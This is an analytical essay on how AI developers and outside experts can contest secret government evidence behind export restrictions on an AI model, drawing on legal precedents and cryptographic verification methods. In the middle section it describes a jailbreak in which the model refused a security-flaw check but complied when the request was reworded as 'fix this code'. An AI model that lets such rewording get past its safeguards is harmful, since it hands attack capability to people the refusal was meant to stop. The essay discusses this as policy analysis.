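In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a French-Algerian man whom Britain had refused to readmit for security reasons. It held that he must at least be told the essence of the grounds against him. To withhold the rest, officials must convince a judge that disclosing it would harm national security. If they fail and still refuse to disclose it, the court must decide on the evidence the person has seen.

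*Kadi II*, decided the following month, placed a further burden on officials. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as an associate of al-Qaeda. The court held that officials must give him their reasons and respond to his comments, and that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one reason sufficient to justify the freeze. Judges could examine secret evidence without showing it to him. They found one allegation, that companies he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists, too vague because it did not name the companies, the recipients or the dates. Other reasons were specific enough, but nobody had given the court evidence to support them, so Kadi won.

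None of the British or European rules applied to the June order. The table shows what each tool could have offered Anthropic if it had been available.

| Tool | What Anthropic could have answered | What it could not have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified evidence (*Ralls*) | Amazon's report, if officials relied on it | The NSA's review, if it was classified |
| Unclassified summary (*Al Haramain*) | The concern that the summary named | Anything the summary omitted or misstated |
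| Cleared lawyer or engineer (*Al Haramain*) | The NSA's methods and reasoning | Points that required help from uncleared colleagues |
| Judge reading alone | Nothing directly, though a judge might notice a missing comparison | Mistakes that only a specialist would see |
| Special advocate | Gaps and contradictions in the review | Facts about Fable 5 that the advocate had not known to ask about |
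| Gist (*AF*, *ZZ*) | A specific allegation, such as access from one country in one month | The reliability of the source |
| Review of reasons (*Kadi II*) | Each stated reason, which officials would then have to support in court | Evidence that only the judges saw |

### Why the TikTok courts could set the secrets aside

Judges can avoid the problem if the public evidence is enough to decide the case. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, sold it. The government defended the law partly with classified filings that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Both courts said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional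 concerns".

The public record was unusually useful in TikTok's case because the main facts were about ownership, data and law. TikTok collected data on about 170 million American users, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to help China's intelligence services. TikTok disputed how serious the danger was, but it could see those facts and respond to them.

A restriction on an AI model might depend entirely on a secret test. If the judges ignored the test, the government would probably lose even if the danger was real. If they read it in private, the company could lose without knowing why. The 2010 ruling on the Iranian group left this situation unresolved.

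It also mattered that Congress had written the TikTok law, because judges could then uphold it on public grounds alone. But if Commerce said it had relied on a secret evaluation, a judge applying the *Chenery* rule couldn't substitute a better public argument about Fable 5.

### Anthropic's argument about notice

Anthropic has used the rule in *Ralls* against the Pentagon. The 2018 supply chain law normally requires officials to notify a company, usually with the information behind the proposed exclusion, and give it 30 days to respond. They can act first if an urgent national security interest requires it. In its brief, Anthropic said it received notice on 4 March, after the exclusion had taken effect, and the supporting documents only on 19 March. That was hours before the government had to reply to Anthropic's request for a suspension.

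According to Anthropic's brief, officials accepted that they had given no earlier notice, relied on the exception for urgent cases, and argued that a chance to respond afterwards was enough. Hegseth had explained the urgency in a single sentence, in which he said there was an urgent interest but did not say what it was.

Anthropic answered that the department had known about the company's contract terms for more than a year, was still negotiating with the company, and had allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. This is persuasive, though not conclusive, because the long phase-out may show only that Claude was hard to replace. Still, it is hard to see why the department could wait six months to remove Claude but not 30 days to hear from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the exclusion.

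Anthropic says it would have used those 30 days to explain that it had no access to a model running on the department's systems, a point the government did not rebut in the San Francisco court. That explanation might have removed a weak reason for the government's action. It might not have changed the result, though, because the government told the same court that it would have taken no action if Anthropic had accepted its contract terms.

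### A gist that engineers can test

For a capability claim, the most useful gist is a test that the company can reproduce. "Fable 5 could help foreign hackers" is as hard to answer as the allegation about Kadi's unnamed companies. Officials could instead have provided a gist like this invented one: "On 10 June, with its safeguards on, Fable 5 accepted a request to repair a medium-sized open-source program and produced working attack code for one flaw in 8 of 10 attempts. We have not tested other models."

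It identifies the version by date and gives the type of task and the success rate, but not the prompts or the program's name. Anthropic could run the same kind of task on similar software and try it on rival models. In June it had similar information. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. That description and the report it had obtained were enough for its rough comparison that evening.

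The number of attempts tells the company what a different result means. Suppose Anthropic repeats the task 50 times and succeeds in only five, or 10%. If that were also the true rate in the government's test, the chance of exactly eight successes in ten attempts would be

45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² ≈ 0.0000004,

or about four in ten million, and nine or ten successes would be rarer still. Luck can't reasonably explain the gap, so the two teams must have tested different things, perhaps using different prompts. But if officials had reported one success in one attempt, the chance would be 10%, and luck would be a plausible explanation.

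If the company can't reproduce the result, that doesn't prove officials wrong, because they may know a trick that the company has missed. The company can still test other models for comparison without the trick. But to show that the jailbreak is narrow, it needs to know the trick and try it on more dangerous tasks.

A person accused of visiting a training camp has to reconstruct a past event, perhaps from memory, whereas a developer usually still has the model and may also have a record of the government's test. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Given a date and a rough description of the test, its staff might have found it in their logs, provided the testers had used the ordinary service. The logs are lost if officials wait too long. The developer also controls them, so officials would have good reason to ask for the originals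 rather than a summary.

Lutnick's formal finding was harder to rebut with technical evidence because it concerned foreign intelligence users. Anthropic could search its accounts for suspicious activity, but finding none would not prove that no spy had access. The search would be more useful if the government named even a country and a month. Those details might also expose the source, for example if the government learned of the access by intercepting a single message shared among a few people. Officials have a better reason for secrecy in that situation than when describing their own test of a commercial product.

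The risk of exposing a flaw is usually smaller when officials share it only with the developer, which has to know about a jailbreak to repair it. Officials might still hold back evidence if a test revealed an unrepaired flaw in another company's software and they wanted to warn that company first, if they suspected an employee of the developer, or if an intelligence agency wanted to keep using the flaw. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the June demonstration as minor and already known. If that was accurate, showing them to its engineers would have revealed little.

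### Meetings, licences and requests to reconsider

A technical meeting is often the quickest way to contest evidence. The June talks took less than three weeks, while the *Ralls* case took about three years. In a meeting, each side can run the disputed task in front of the other. But a meeting doesn't give the company a right to an answer, and officials may use it to bargain over something else.

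A company has firmer rights if it applies for a licence. The export rules require BIS, the export-control bureau, to explain its specific concerns before refusing a licence, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. A company could therefore apply for a narrow licence, perhaps for one foreign employee or a Canadian hospital, partly to learn the government's objection. This may be slow, because officials have up to 90 days to decide or refer the dispute to the President. For an application made on 12 June, that period would have run until 10 September.

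A company can also appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, normally within 45 days. The under secretary in June was Kessler, who could have corrected a factual mistake but would hardly have been an independent judge of his own bureau's letter.

Other agencies accept requests to reconsider, with mixed results. The Oregon charity asked the Treasury to review its 2004 designation. In 2008, the Treasury kept the charity on the list and gave two additional reasons for doing so. A deadline for decisions would make these requests much more useful, especially for companies contesting warnings about AI models, since the models may be out of date within a year.

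Some companies may not object because they fear retaliation. They need licences, government contracts and officials' goodwill, and may expect a lawsuit to hurt them more than the order would. Steptoe noted in 2015 that *Ralls* was the only lawsuit brought over a CFIUS review. It also pointed out that the committee's claimed power to impose orders weakened companies' bargaining position even when the committee did not use it. Kessler's remark about the "tools" at his disposal could weaken AI developers' position in the same way.

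There is some sign of this caution in the supply chain litigation. Anthropic's April brief lists several technology trade associations as supporters, along with OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, but no rival developer of leading AI models appears under its own name. Rivals may have been unwilling to help a competitor, so the list is weak evidence of fear. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but a much smaller company, Legion Legaltech, brought the court challenge to the June order.

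The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them, but the company has to prove that its speech caused the punishment, which is difficult when officials can cite a secret security reason. A trade association can complain on a member's behalf without naming it, although an agency that has sent only one "is informed" letter will know who is complaining. Officials therefore can't assume that a company accepts their evidence just because it obeys an order and says nothing.

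## How can outside experts test a claim when the evidence is secret?

A company can also ask an outsider to judge the evidence against it. Anthropic gave Amazon's report on Fable 5 to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Within days, more than 100 security professionals signed a letter asking officials to lift the order, although most had not read the report.

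In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris described how Amazon's researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus, an older Anthropic line, to check the code for security problems. Fable 5 declined, but complied when the researchers changed the request to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the models' answers into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps.

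Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass", but the facts she reported support the officials on that point. Fable 5 refused a task under one description and did it under another, so a safeguard failed. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, which an attacker could exploit. But nothing Moussouris described involved Mythos's most dangerous ability, linking several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

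Her account is good evidence of what the report contained but weaker evidence of what Fable 5 could do, because she judged a description of the tests and does not mention repeating them. If the NSA's review went further than Amazon's report, she could not judge whether the order was out of proportion to what the NSA found.

Anthropic also chose Moussouris. She was well qualified, served on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She seems to have received the report before anyone expected an order, so Anthropic probably did not pick her to win a public argument. But a company can choose an expert whose views it already knows, and she had spent years negotiating export-control exemptions for defensive security work.

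A company can also consult several experts and publicise only the kindest. If each of five experts independently had a 30% chance of taking its side, the chance of at least one favourable opinion would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", so choosing her may even have hurt Anthropic. A company can remove the doubt by naming its outside readers before they start.

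SC Media counted 126 signatories to the letter, including at least 26 current and former security chiefs and the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer. They knew from their own work that other models could find and exploit software flaws. But they could not say what the secret evidence contained, and signing the letter did not mean that each of them had tested the claim. Many also had an interest in getting the model back for their own defensive work. One critic, Davi Ottenheimer, also opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

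The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, was more specific, saying in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon did not claim otherwise. An official with contrary evidence could have answered him directly.

### Tests that need no access

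Outside experts can often test a claim based on secret evidence by checking what else would be true if the claim were. If Amazon's technique gave people an ability that only Fable 5 had, other models should fail at the same task. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi as models that could do it. Anthropic's comparison tests also suggested that other models could. Moussouris's description is detailed enough for outsiders to check this independently by planting new flaws in an open-source program, asking several models to fix the code, and counting the flaws they find. The flaws should be new because the models' training data may describe old ones.

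A single success shows that a rival model can do the task, but a single failure proves much less. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰). It takes roughly 100 straight failures to bring the highest plausible success rate down to 3%. An official who says that no other model can do the task therefore needs far more test attempts than a critic who says that one can.

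In June, the order itself hindered outside testing. Outsiders could test the rival models, but from the night of 12 June the public could not reproduce Amazon's original result, because Fable 5 was offline and then came back with a classifier that blocked the technique. Officials could have let a few independent testers keep using the original version of Fable 5.

Attacks on cryptography vary in how easily outsiders can check them. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, contrasts the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up and is harder to check. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, would help, but a human expert would still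 have to confirm that the theorem matches its author's description.

The public has neither code nor a theorem with which to check the secret findings of December, so it can only watch what informed people do. Soghoian notes that NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the standards that quantum computers threaten. Valsorda's guess would gain support if NIST retired 256-bit elliptic curves well before RSA, though NIST might choose a single date to avoid giving a clue. Hints from people who have been briefed are less useful. Shostack (2026) reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Cloudflare's Matthew Prince first told people "do not ignore this", then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines.

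### Sealed reports

An agency that can't publish its evidence now can still commit itself to it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An agency could use this as follows:

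1. It writes a dated report with the claim, the tests and its level of confidence.
2. It adds a long random number to the file.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it with the warning, in a place where it can't alter the hash later.
4. It keeps the file secret until the reason for secrecy ends.
5. It releases the file, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The secret 256-bit random number in the file makes it infeasible to guess the file's contents from its hash. If the file held only the sentence "The weak algorithm is P-256", a hostile laboratory could try 50 likely names in that sentence, hash each version, and see which hash matched.

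If a file's hash matches the one the agency published earlier, that exact file must have existed when the agency published the hash. The match does not prove that the file's contents are true, because an agency can publish the hash of a mistaken or dishonest report. It could also publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the agency should number its hashes in a public register and eventually account for every one.

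Blacking out one name changes the hash of the whole file, so the agency has to plan for redaction before it computes the hash. It can hash each part separately, adding a different random number to each. If it did this for the fifteen-entry record proposed for 12 June, it could later release twelve entries and keep three secret, and readers could still check the twelve.

Sealing the June evidence would have taken minutes and revealed nothing at the time. Once opened, the file would have shown whether CAISI's evaluation was already in the record when Lutnick sent his letter, which Kessler's testimony left unclear. It would also have shown whether officials had compared Fable 5 with other models.

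Anthropic and OpenAI published no hash with their December statement. A hash would have been compatible with their decision to withhold the exact dates of discovery, because it shows only that a document existed by the day the hash was published. It could have helped in any later argument over who found the weaknesses first. Soghoian wonders whether the NSA already knew about them, which could be checked with a hash the NSA had published earlier but not with one from the companies.

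### Zero-knowledge proofs

The public has to wait to check a sealed report, but a zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm immediately that a claim is true without seeing the evidence. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone runs a public program that adds two private numbers, then proves that the answer was 5. The checker learns that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

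The same idea works if the public program has a security flaw and the private input is the attack that triggers it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for such proofs. The tool turns a run of the program into a mathematical statement that holds only if every step obeyed the program's rules and something forbidden happened, such as a read outside the permitted memory.

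They used the tool to prove flaws in old versions of three programs. One flaw was Heartbleed, a leak in the OpenSSL encryption library. Ordinary security tools can warn that a program may leak data, but a warning would not have been enough here, so they designed their method to prove that the program does leak data. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar use for blockchains, where a proof could show that a hidden series of transactions drains an account.

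The flaws described in *Cheesecloth* were already public. In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a new result, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). They had designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for breaking the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that Bitcoin uses. They estimated that a future quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units of memory, could run either circuit in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. The researchers withheld the circuits but published a proof of their size.

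Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, said they wanted a proof because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may itself do harm. Bitcoin's fall in December, after a warning with no technical evidence, gives some support to their argument.

The proof works by running a public simulator on the hidden circuit. The simulator tries the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and operations. If the circuit gave wrong answers for one input in a thousand, its chance of passing would be

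0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 8,000. The tests cover one essential building block of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. They do not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built yet.

In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's. Google's simulator did not check instructions against its list of 18 permitted ones, so an invalid instruction could perform an operation without being counted. Another bug let Trail of Bits reset qubits in a way that no real quantum circuit could. Google's original software accepted the forged proof that the circuit used none of the most demanding operations, when it really used nearly six million. Babbush and colleagues released a second version that fixes the problem. Trail of Bits says the forgery does not affect Google's scientific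 claims.

People who rely on such a proof have to trust the software instead of the experts who made the claim, which can be an improvement if outsiders can inspect the software. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and instructions. An agency that kept its checking program secret would lose this protection. Symbolic Software (2026) had questioned the evidence for Google's result two weeks before the forgery and warned fellow cryptographers against settling for "probably correct".

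### Could a proof have supported the December claims?

A zero-knowledge proof suits claims of the form "I have something that does this", such as a claim to have a new attack on cryptography. The method would depend on whether the companies can afford to run their attacks.

Several organisations might be able to jointly create new public keys for a range of cryptographic systems without anyone knowing the private keys. A company would then prove that it had recovered at least one private key, without revealing which. Readers would learn that someone had broken one of the listed systems, and a hostile laboratory would learn little more. The organisations would have to be independent enough not to secretly pool their knowledge and give the company a private key.

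If the attacks still need too much computing power to run, a company has no recovered key to use as proof. It would have to prove how much computing power its attack needs instead, as Google did. The company would find it hard to give a useful figure without naming the system attacked, and rivals could learn from the figure alone how large an improvement was possible. The agencies' assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat is compatible with the attacks being runnable or not, so outsiders can't tell whether the easier proof, using a recovered key, was available.

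The method would have helped much less in June. Officials could have proved that a hidden piece of code exploited a flaw, but to prove that Fable 5 had written it, they would also have had to prove every step of the model's computation. That takes a lot of computing power because a large model performs an enormous number of steps to write an answer. A proof that someone has an exploit also cannot show that other models could not have produced it. Someone would still have had to run the comparison test, which was the main evidence missing in June.

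### Reviewers who see the evidence

In late November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Its members include Dan Boneh, a co-author of Google's paper, and Eran Tromer, a co-author of *Cheesecloth*. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that all members serve in a personal capacity.

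On 16 November, Anthropic showed several of these cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that Anthropic's attack would take vastly more computation against the new standards than older attacks that are already impractical. Attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations; the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The group also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried, because a serious attempt that fails is also evidence.

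Other cryptographers can check that assessment because Anthropic published the results the same day, but they can't check the secret December findings. Soghoian understands that the people who know about those findings have sworn secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. If that is too risky, officials and reviewers could agree beforehand to publish a short verdict that reports any disagreement. Without such an agreement, the public can't tell whether a reviewer is silent because of doubts or because of a promise of secrecy.

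An American precedent shows that a panel can judge a secret system correctly on one question while leaving other flaws unexamined. In 1993 the government let five outside experts examine Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed for the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities unlock them. The experts reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking the cipher. After the government declassified it in 1998, researchers found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher, so the panel's verdict held, though with little margin. However, in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze had found a way to defeat the chip's unlocking feature, which the panel's report on the cipher did not cover. A panel in June might likewise have confirmed that Amazon's technique worked without examining whether it mattered.

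Allied agencies already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and British officials confirmed the December discovery within a day of the American warning. But an ally may rely on the same briefing, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that shares secrets with it, so its confirmation is stronger evidence if it repeats the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute had the skills to do that in June, since it had already evaluated Mythos Preview, but the order barred it from the newest model. A government that wants independent confirmation should exempt the testers from any restriction it places on the model.

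Private auditors could provide a more regular check. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed four assurance levels in January 2026. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Moussouris's reading of a single report would not reach the lowest level. Such a scale would help officials explain how thoroughly someone had checked a company's claim, but auditors inside Anthropic would still not see what the NSA had found.

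Any of these reviewers will be more convincing if neither side picks them alone. In June, Commerce and Anthropic could each have proposed names, struck out those they objected to, and drawn the panel by lot from the rest. A shared fund could pay reviewers a fixed fee, agreed before the work began, so that a favourable verdict would not bring them more money or a better chance of being hired again. It would help to choose the pool before a dispute, because few leading experts on AI have security clearances and many of those who do have worked for the agencies they would be checking. The open letter's signatories asked for "appropriate time given to remediate" before enforcement, according to Defense One (2026). A panel could have used the same time to test the claim.

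### Scoring old warnings

Secrecy should eventually end so that outsiders can check whether officials were right. US classification rules often keep documents secret for ten years, and sometimes for 25 or more, by which time checking them would not teach anyone much about AI. A better rule would release the evidence after a specified event, such as when a flaw is repaired or public models gain the same ability, or on a fixed date if that event never happens. In the June case, Anthropic had described the technique and repaired the flaw by 30 June, so the government had little reason left to hide whether it had run a comparison test.

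If officials state probabilities, anyone can score them. The Brier score takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and squares it. Lower is better. Suppose that half of an agency's claims prove true. An official who gave every claim a 90% chance would average

(0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 2 = 0.41,

whereas one who gave every claim 50% would score 0.25. The score punishes unjustified confidence.

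This method is informative only after a fair number of warnings. If an agency gives five claims an 80% chance each and only three prove true, the estimates may still have been sound, since an agency with accurate estimates would do that badly or worse about 26% of the time. With 12 right out of 20, the chance is about 3%. An agency might also release its successes and keep its failures secret, so an outside body such as GAO should score every warning in the register of hashes, or a random sample.

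Scorers should focus more on capability claims than on predictions of attacks. If a warning persuades people to repair their systems and no attack follows, the warning may still have been right. "No other available model can do this" is a better claim to score because repairs don't affect whether it was true, as long as scorers test it against the models available on the date of the warning.

The critics' claims should be tested the same way. Moussouris wrote in June that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's account of its new classifier is accurate, she was wrong about the fix, at least for that one technique, and partly right about the effect on defenders. She also predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months", but nobody can properly test that prediction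 because she gave no date.

| Method | Access needed | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing other models | None, if the task is known | That a rival can do the same task | That the secret evidence contains nothing worse |
| Published hash | None at first; the file later | That a report existed by a certain date and nobody has changed it | That the report is true |
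| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the checking software | That someone has an attack that meets a stated test | That nobody else has one, or that the software has no bugs |
| Reader chosen by the company | One document | What that document contains | What officials saw elsewhere, or what other readers would think |
| Independent panel with clearances | The secret evidence, and ideally the model | Whether the finding holds up when others repeat it | Anything outside the question put to the panel |
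| Allied agency | Shared intelligence or the model | That a second government accepts the finding | Independence, unless it repeats the work |
| Independent audit | The company's systems and staff | Whether the company's own claims are accurate | What the government's secret evidence shows |
| Later release and scoring | The full record, after a delay | How often an agency's claims prove true | Whether today's warning is right |
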